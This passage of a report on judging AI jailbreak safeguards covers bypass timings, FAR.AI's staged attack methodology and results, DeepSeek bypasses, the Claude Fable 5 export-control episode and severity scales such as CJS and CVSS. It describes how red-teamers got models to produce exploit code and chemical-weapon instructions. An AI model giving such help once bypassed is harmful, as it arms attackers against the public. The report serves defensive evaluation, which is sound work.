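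Seven hours of expert work would cost less than $4,000 at the hourly rate implied by Anthropic's largest bounty. The novice in the example safety case could easily afford that, but he would still have to find an expert willing to help him.

Progress has been uneven. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to bypass for biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour to bypass and others about five hours. The institute has also found requests in categories the safeguards were supposed to cover that models answered without any bypass.

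The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found little sign that more intelligent models are harder to fool. Differences in the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' effort and investment, which would also explain why biological requests, on which they have spent the most, are so much better defended. In a safety case, evidence about one kind of request is therefore of very little use for judging another.

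### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

These results are hard to compare across companies because each test had its own questions, testers and rules. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against the leading models of four companies. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

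The researchers tested attacks in stages because trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal in that field if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set.

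| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per bypass found at random | Estimated cost for an attacker who needs only one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
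| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 and nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal in at least one field. The expert's attacks mostly succeeded in the same fields as the random ones, so random search seems to be a good way to find weak spots, even if it understates how weak they are. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

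One cost column gives the average, which is the researchers' total spending on a model divided by the number of bypasses they found. The other estimates what an attacker would spend by testing candidates one at a time and stopping at the first universal bypass. This estimate also gives less weight to successful attacks that are near-copies of one another, because they represent fewer separate weaknesses. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that two models "each broke for under $300", which is true of the average but not of the second estimate for Gemini. The summary also describes a $58 attack on Grok that works in every field tested, but the full results contain no universal bypass for Grok 4.5 in biology.

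In biology, the expert had found ten universal bypasses in the previous version, Grok 4.3, but found none in Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. This fits Davies's view that safeguards improve where a company works on them.

Two features of the test make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider especially effective against well-defended models. Their automated grader also missed about 24% of the successes that human graders recognised and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. Two other features make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to help with an attack.

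FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on July 29, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a clean result. On August 3, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal bypass that had made the same model help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and helped write the leaderboard report. The two findings are consistent because the leaderboard covers only a fixed set of attacks, so a clean result doesn't show that no bypass exists.

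### DeepSeek's downloadable model

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested a different kind of model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three bypasses, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field they tested, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. The bypasses took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, and the model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding.

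Someone had already posted the 15-minute bypass on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the successor. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked the bypass, but DeepSeek can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A safety case for a downloadable model therefore can't rely on a promise to repair the safeguards within a month, and would have to argue that the model is safe without safeguards.

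### Models released in autumn 2026

The most recent results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and uses what it learns to test new models. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help from the model:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
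| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a contest between 24 models later that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These are rates for single answers, so even a low rate doesn't show whether a model has a universal bypass. If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts. Getting 30 answers would take about 2,100 attempts, and more than a hundred accounts if the developer banned users after 20 attempts. But real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds something that works will use it again. If it works on most requests, he may need only a few dozen more attempts.

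### What "none found" means

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a safeguard and find no universal bypass. If testers discover such bypasses at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). At a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, finding none would be even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about three divided by the amount of testing.

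That limit still allows many bypasses if many people attack the product. Ten thousand people who each try for ten hours would put in 100,000 hours, and at 3 bypasses per 1,000 hours they would find 300.

| Hours of testing with nothing found | Highest plausible rate per 1,000 hours | Finds this would allow in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 300 |
| 1,736 (Anthropic's production version) | 1.7 | 170 |
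| 3,200 (low estimate for the 2025 prototype) | 0.9 | 90 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a bypass to rule out a rate above one bypass per 100,000 hours of attack. At exactly that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bypass, and even one could be enough, since other attackers can copy it.

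Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to get their figure of $14,200, which is a lower limit on what attackers would spend on average. Some would succeed after spending less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and successes came at random, an attacker with $1,420 would succeed almost one time in ten.

The assumption of a constant rate is unrealistic, partly because it treats a hundred people who each work for ten hours as equivalent to ten people who each work for a hundred. If a bypass takes any tester at least 30 hours to develop, people who each stop after ten hours will never find it, however many of them there are. If all 405 people whom Anthropic invited to the first test had taken part, they would have averaged about 12 hours each. Some must have spent much longer than others, and the longest individual efforts probably matter more than the total hours.

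Real attackers could do better than the calculation suggests. Some are more skilled than bounty hunters, as the experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage design were. They can automate the search, so they get much more out of each hour of human work. They also share what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to bypass safeguards. Finally, the calculation applies to a fixed product, while companies keep releasing new models and features that nobody has tested for 1,000 hours.

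Other differences favour the developer. Most attackers are less skilled than professional testers, don't get a score after each attempt, and risk losing their accounts. The 300 bypasses might also be variations on two or three ideas, in which case a few repairs would stop them all. A persistent attacker may give up on a well-defended model and try a weaker one. That helps the developer's safety case but does little for anyone else as long as models like Grok 4.5 cost so much less to bypass.

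The most useful information a developer can publish with a clean result is how many people searched, how skilled they were, how long the most persistent ones worked, and what tools they had. "No universal bypass in 1,736 hours" is much stronger evidence if those hours include a month of work by each of several experts.

### Unbreakable, costly or quickly repaired

Given the institute's record, nobody could defend a claim that current safeguards are unbreakable.

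The results support a claim that some safeguards take a lot of effort to break, provided the developer specifies the model, the kind of request and the attackers. Testers have needed many hours to get past Anthropic's recent classifiers on questions about weapons, and low-effort combinations of public techniques failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The same claim would be false for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four fields out of five. The developer also needs to date the claim, because automated attacks are getting better.

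There is much less evidence that companies repair bypasses quickly, because these tests timed only the attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it, but this depends on the company reading the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal bypass with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its repairs had taken longer than it hoped.

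This is a serious gap because the example safety case relies on the developer to respond within a month. A developer could test whether it can do this by giving the repaired system back to the people who broke it and publishing the number of days between their first report and the first version they could not break.

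## How was the Claude Fable 5 bypass judged, and what rating scales followed?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a bypass, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. Anthropic had a fix in place 18 days after the government's order. This is one of the few public figures for how long a company takes to fix a bypass, although it also includes time spent on negotiations. During that time, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and they had no common scale for judging it. Anthropic drafted one soon afterwards.

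### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to defend software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is built on the same model, Anthropic had to argue that the safeguards prevented users from accessing that ability, rather than that Fable 5 lacked the ability to do harm. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

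When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that making any model fully robust is probably impossible, and it warned users that its cautious filters would sometimes block harmless requests. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, Anthropic's launch documentation also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards in single exchanges within hours. Within days the institute had extended the method to long tasks that the model carries out step by step.

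Soon after the launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had also found a bypass. The researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had found bypasses as well.

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

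The order did not fit the problem well. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, Americans could have kept using the bypass. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was never available to the public and had fewer safeguards to bypass.

On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

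### What the government and Anthropic said

In its brief public explanation, the government cited national security and said that the report of the bypass came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access to the model. A source's credibility is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but it doesn't show how much harm the bypass could do, since a credible source can also report a minor problem.

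Anthropic at first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the written report with Amazon and the government, it made two arguments.

Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. It named eight of these, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If an attacker can get the same output from a model already on the market, the bypass gives them no uplift.

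This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers only had to show that they could get past the safeguards and may not have looked for the hardest flaw they could make the model find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it described cover only what Amazon reported. It also didn't explain how it had prompted the other models, which matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily when it is pointed to the faulty lines than when it has to search the whole program.

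Anthropic's other argument was that the finding lay inside its safety margin.

### How a safety margin works

A safety margin is a range of requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and only requests above 60 could do real harm. A developer who wants few false alarms might block everything above 50, while one who wants a wide margin might block everything above 20.

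Somebody then finds a wording that makes any request look 15 points safer. The first developer's classifier now lets through requests with a true score of up to 65, some of which are harmful, while the second developer's lets through only requests up to 35, none of which are harmful. A bypass would have to make requests look more than 40 points safer to get anything harmful past the second classifier. But the second developer's customers can't get answers to requests between 20 and 50, nearly all of which are legitimate.

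Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It divides bypasses into three groups. A minor bypass unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically considers its severity low to moderate because the attacker can do little with it. A universal bypass unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In Anthropic's view, every bypass of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

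A wide margin gives less protection if a bypass disguises some requests better than others. An attacker might find a wording that hides 50 points of danger in one request but none in the others. That would be a narrow harmful bypass, and it would get through both classifiers in the example.

To decide whether Amazon's finding was minor, outsiders need to know what the classifiers should have blocked. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list with four categories:

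| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
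| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow everything, apart from false alarms |

The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found seem to belong in the third row, as Anthropic says, but only because other models can find them too. Anthropic's two arguments are therefore not independent. If the comparison with weaker models were flawed, the vulnerabilities would move up to the second row and out of the safety margin.

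The exploit code is harder to classify. The second row includes developing exploits, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The row has an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic may have had good reason to treat the code as routine, since a short demonstration that a flaw is real may fall well short of a working attack, and defenders regularly use such demonstrations. Still, someone who had read only the list would probably expect the classifiers to block the code.

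### What outsiders made of it

Researchers outside the dispute had little information while Fable 5 was offline. On June 26, Ben Hayum of CNAS wrote that the severity was unresolved. He thought the episode showed the problem with having no standing process in which the government reproduces a reported bypass, tries it on other companies' models and then rates it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models closely resembles the step of trying the bypass on other models, except that the company was assessing its own product.

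FAR.AI's comparison of four models gives some independent support to the claim that no easy universal bypass existed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in late July that Fable 5 had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which included requests for help with hacking. But FAR.AI ran its tests in June and July, and the public could use Fable 5 only from June 9 to 12 and from July 1 onward, so much of the testing probably took place after the repair. If so, the results are weaker evidence about the safeguards that Amazon's researchers defeated. FAR.AI was also looking for universal bypasses, and nobody had claimed that Amazon's was one.

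Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* focused more on the proposed rating scale than on the bypass. It called Anthropic's June 30 announcement probably one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety, mostly because of what the suspension meant for the industry.

### Which claims the finding contradicted

Anthropic published no safety case for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but it made several statements that could have served as claims in one.

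| Claim | When Anthropic made it | After Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| No model can be made fully robust against bypasses | At launch | Supported |
| The safeguards err on the side of caution | At launch | Still plausible, but they missed requests they should have caught |
| Nobody has found a universal bypass of Fable 5 | June 30 | Unaffected |
| Fable 5 gives the public no unique offensive capabilities | June 30 | Unaffected, if the technique can't find more than Amazon reported |
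| The layers of defence together make misuse very difficult | June 30 | Largely untested |
| The classifiers block the automatic generation of exploits | July | Contradicted in one case, unless the demonstration doesn't count as an exploit |

The finding weakened the claims about what the classifiers catch more than it weakened the claims about harm, which were the least affected and matter more for consequence severity. The claim about layers is largely untested because Amazon's researchers were not trying to hide. Anthropic also analyses patterns of use after the fact, so it might have closed the account of a criminal who used the same technique for weeks. Anthropic has published nothing about whether its monitoring detected the researchers.

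The claim about universal bypasses does not fit easily with what Anthropic had disclosed at launch. If the UK AI Security Institute had a method that worked in single exchanges and then in long tasks, Anthropic presumably either did not consider it universal or did not count it because the testers had used an earlier version. Sources disagree about how broadly a bypass must work to count as universal, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which explanation is right.

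Four of the six claims date from after the finding. Anthropic may well have held the same views before the launch, and it had good reason to explain itself once the government had intervened. But a claim a company writes after a failure is weak evidence that the safeguards worked as intended. If Anthropic had published its list of categories on June 9, Amazon and the government could have checked the finding against it on June 12.

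### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That claim matters as much as the block rate, because if exactly 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in the report, not variations on it.

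When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It has its own safeguards, which might block the request. But if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair can't have reduced expected harm by much. Its main benefits were closing a gap in what the classifiers catch and satisfying the government.

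Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags other users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Unlike in its 2025 repair experiment, it gave no figure. Without one, nobody outside the company can judge whether blocking a low-risk technique justified flagging more harmless requests.

The margin can also narrow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes later changes that made the company's biology classifier block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Such changes affect how testers should count bypasses, because an answer that required a bypass in June may not require one a few months later.

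The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, so this general praise doesn't settle how bad the bypass was.

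### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic first outlined a rating scale in its announcement of June 30 and published a fuller draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "Informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The person rating a bypass scores it on four axes. Two describe what the attacker gains, and two describe how soon the bypass could become a real-world problem.

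| Axis | What it measures | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
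| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A bypass that gives expert-level help with hacking but works only for someone who has spent years learning to manipulate chatbots would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

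The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a bypassed model reports a hundred vulnerabilities, of which three are real. An expert could pick out the three, but a novice would have to check all hundred without knowing how. Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker still has to supply the judgement they wanted from the model.

The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Raters can use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it.

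Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. The bypass may have produced one output so dangerous that it needs a response on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. It may exploit something fundamental about the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may combine with other unrepaired bypasses into something worse than any of them alone.

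The second rule makes it harder for a developer to understate the severity of an embarrassing result. But scoring the axes, especially capability gain, also takes judgement, and the rule doesn't stop a rater from scoring them too low. This matters because developers often do the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies contest the severity of bypasses that outsiders report.

The two rules may also conflict. Under the draft, scoring ends when a bypass gets a zero for capability gain, but Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include the risk that a bypass combines dangerously with another one. It isn't clear whether a rater can still raise the level for that reason after a zero.

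The scale would probably give the Amazon bypass its lowest rating, CJS-0 (informational), even though this was the first bypass to lead to export controls on an AI model. If weaker models can produce everything the bypass yields, its capability gain is zero, which makes it CJS-0. A rater who suspected that the technique could find harder vulnerabilities would score capability gain above zero and then rate the other axes. Breadth would presumably also be above zero, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Discoverability would be low if Amazon's researchers had kept the method to themselves.

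The government and Anthropic would thus have disagreed more specifically, about a single score. That would have been progress, because they could have settled the disagreement by testing the technique on harder targets. But Anthropic drafted the scale shortly after defending itself by arguing that weaker models could do the same, and the scoring now ends if that argument holds. Uplift is the right measure for judging consequence severity, but it would still be better if someone other than the developer decided when uplift is zero.

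### The same behaviour, two ratings

Anthropic applies the first rule to its Log4Shell example. For December 2021, the bypass counts as a real capability gain, so the rater goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only Log4Shell, breadth is zero, which lowers the total. But the flaw was critical, hard to discover and present in a huge amount of software, so a rater could use the floor rule to raise the level.

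Today the capability gain is zero, so the bypass is CJS-0 even if it is public and works on the first try.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means that a rating needs a date and that somebody has to revise it when other tools improve. The rating might also have to go up. For example, a secret technique scores zero on discoverability, but it would get the full score on that axis as soon as it leaked.

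The rule creates a sharp jump at the bottom of the scale. A public bypass that works on every kind of attack at the first try, with full scores on the last three axes, is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero. If the capability gain is one, the total is only three points below the maximum. The rating then depends on whether the rater thinks the model is slightly better than existing tools or no better, which is about the hardest distinction to make reliably.

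A moving baseline may also let risk increase gradually across the industry, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". With this baseline, a company measures only what its own model adds to the tools already available, which lets it respond to changes in the world. Measuring against a fixed date gives the company a clear and consistent benchmark, but may put it at a disadvantage when competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards.

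For example, suppose existing tools let a novice carry out 10 of 100 kinds of cyberattack. Six companies then release models one after another, and each model, once bypassed, adds five more. Each time, raters see a gain of only five over the previous baseline and give the bypass a low score. By the end, the novice can carry out 40 kinds of attack, though no bypass received a high rating.

The baseline could also depend on whichever company protects its model least. Anthropic counts other AI models among the tools an attacker already has. If these include models whose safeguards anyone can bypass cheaply, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5, then a bypass of a well-defended model scores low because a rival's safeguards are poor.

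For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses its fixed 2023 baseline, which would have ruled out a comparison with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. One reason to treat cyberattacks differently is that defenders use the same tools to find and repair vulnerabilities, and Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from this than attackers do. But a bypass that scored zero on the CJS scale could still be serious under Anthropic's approach to biology, so the scale can't simply be extended to other kinds of harm.

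### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the industry's second proposal came in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for software flaws. It grades a bypass by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and according to its announcements, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its involvement brings in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in its draft. These six do not include xAI or DeepSeek, whose models have been among the easiest to bypass. A proposal from the Forum also does not commit each member to using it.

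According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members had already signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, including bypasses. A common scale would make these reports easier to compare, so a company that received several could decide which to read first.

The Forum's three criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. CNAS had suggested a different set in June, for use by the government:

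| Question | Anthropic's draft | Forum's proposal, as Ferreira reports it | CNAS's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does the bypass work? | Breadth | Scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Not among the three criteria | Diffusion |
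| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate axis | Not among the three criteria | Depth |
| Does it contradict the developer's claims? | No axis | Not among the three criteria | No axis |

Depth is a useful addition. A bypass may get one forbidden answer and then stop working when the conversation continues, or it may keep working while the model works through a long task by itself. This matters a lot in cyberattacks, since breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps. Raters using Anthropic's draft could account for depth under capability gain or breadth, but they might not all do it the same way.

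CNAS also places more weight on the response. It lists measures from fixing the bypass to requiring proof of identity or cutting off public access, and wants the government to choose one that fits the bypass's severity. If the bypass has made cyberattacks easier for many people, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

### What software scores can teach

Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage the exploit does, not on the date, so Log4Shell still has the 10 it received in 2021. The two systems treat Log4Shell so differently because CVSS rates the danger to a computer that still has the flaw, whereas CJS rates what an attacker gains from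 an AI model that can find it.

CVSS has well-known faults, and some of them could recur in ratings for bypasses. One is that it adds unlike quantities. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the score is basically:

score = impact + exploitability

CVSS caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If impact is zero, the score is zero. Anthropic has the same kind of rule for capability gain.

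Take two flaws. Anyone on the internet can exploit the first without effort, but it exposes only a little data. Its impact is 1.4 and its exploitability 3.9, which gives 5.3. The second exposes all the data, but the attack is difficult and needs the victim's cooperation. Its impact is 3.6 and its exploitability 1.6, which gives 5.2 before more exact figures and rounding up take it to 5.3 as well. A hospital with sensitive records and a shop with a public catalogue would rank the two flaws very differently, but the score treats them as equal. (Version 4, released in 2023, replaced this formula with a table based on expert comparisons.)

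Anthropic's draft also adds its scores, but with better justification. Its levels are roughly logarithmic, so each step multiplies the seriousness. If each point stands for a threefold increase in harm, two extra points make a bypass nine times as serious. Adding points therefore amounts to multiplying the harms, just as the uplift model multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

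Adding the points works only if a point means about the same on every axis, and Anthropic has offered no evidence that it does. Publishing a technique could raise the number of people who have it from one to many thousands, while making it slightly easier to use might raise the number of successful attacks by half. Another problem is that the total mixes present danger with possible future danger. If only a trusted reporter knows a bypass, no attacker can use it, and multiplying by zero attackers gives zero harm, but the draft still counts the points from the other three axes. That is probably sensible, because someone else may find the technique later.

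False precision is less of a problem for Anthropic's CJS scale than for CVSS, because the CJS scale has only five levels. With CVSS, a security team can easily treat a flaw scored 7.2 as more urgent than one scored 7.1, even though two experts may not agree on the first digit. CJS raters are still uncertain, however, and a single point can move a bypass to a level that is several times more or less serious.

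People also can't tell from a score what to do. Partly for this reason, security specialists developed two other systems, both of which Resilient Cyber discusses. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. Its users answer a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and arrive at an instruction, such as to act immediately or to wait for the next scheduled update. In June, Anthropic committed to a definite response only for the most severe class of bypass, promising to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

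0DIN, which pays researchers for AI bypasses, does use its score to make a decision. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes tests that check a model's answer for specific dangerous content and weight some items more than others. In the anthrax test, for instance, an answer must score at least 70% before 0DIN accepts it for a bounty. 0DIN also gives each technique an overall severity score from 0 to 10. The tests are easy to repeat, and the same answer should get the same result no matter who submits it. But they measure how complete a forbidden answer is, so an answer that an attacker could have copied from a library book may score as well as one he could get nowhere else. On Anthropic's scale, the copied answer would count as zero capability gain because the attacker could already get it from the book.

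None of these systems bases its rating on what the developer had claimed. If Anthropic had promised at launch that Fable 5 would never write exploit code for the public, Amazon's demonstration would have refuted that promise, even though Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. If Anthropic had promised only that Fable 5 would write no exploit that other public models couldn't, the demonstration would have been consistent with the promise. The CJS rating would be the same in both cases.

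## How do other industries rate a failed safeguard?

Nuclear regulators and makers of self-driving cars often have to judge failures in which nobody was hurt. Serious accidents are so rare that both groups would learn very little by waiting for one. They judge a failure by how much protection was left, how much the yearly risk rose, or which claim in the safety case turned out to be false.

### The International Nuclear Event Scale

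The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious a nuclear event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is at Level 7 and Three Mile Island is at Level 5. An event that causes a single death from radiation is at Level 4.

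Most nuclear and radiological events harm nobody. In *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the IAEA explains that rating events only by their consequences would put all of these at Level 0, so the scale could not distinguish them. Raters therefore also consider how far an event weakened defence in depth. An event without actual consequences can be rated Level 3 at most, and the maximum is lower if the activity could not cause a major accident even with every safeguard gone.

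For a running reactor, the rater takes five steps:

1. Decide whether anything challenged the protection. The loss of power from the grid is a typical challenge.
2. Look up how often the plant's safety case assumes that this challenge will happen. It is "expected" if the figure is more than once in 100 years, "unlikely" if it is once in 10,000 years or less, and "possible" in between.
3. Decide how much of the protection was working.
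4. Read the basic level from a table.
5. Add one level if the event revealed bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a common cause, which is a single cause that can disable several devices meant to back each other up. The total still cannot exceed Level 3.

The IAEA has one table for challenges that happened and another for challenges that did not. In this combined version, the three entries in each cell are for expected, possible and unlikely challenges, in that order:

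| Protection that was working | The challenge happened | The challenge did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0; 1; 2 | 0; 0; 0 |
| The minimum the plant needs to keep running under its rules | 1 or 2; 2 or 3; 2 or 3 | 0; 0; 0 |
| Less than that, but enough to cope | 2 or 3; 2 or 3; 2 or 3 | 1 or 2; 1; 1 |
| Not enough | At least 3, because an accident has occurred | 3; 2; 1 |

Suppose a reactor has four diesel generators in case the grid fails. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is rated Level 0. If the operator discovers that all four have been broken for a month, the event is probably rated Level 3, even if the grid never failed in that time. Grid failures are fairly common, so only luck prevented an accident.

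### A Level 2 event in Sweden

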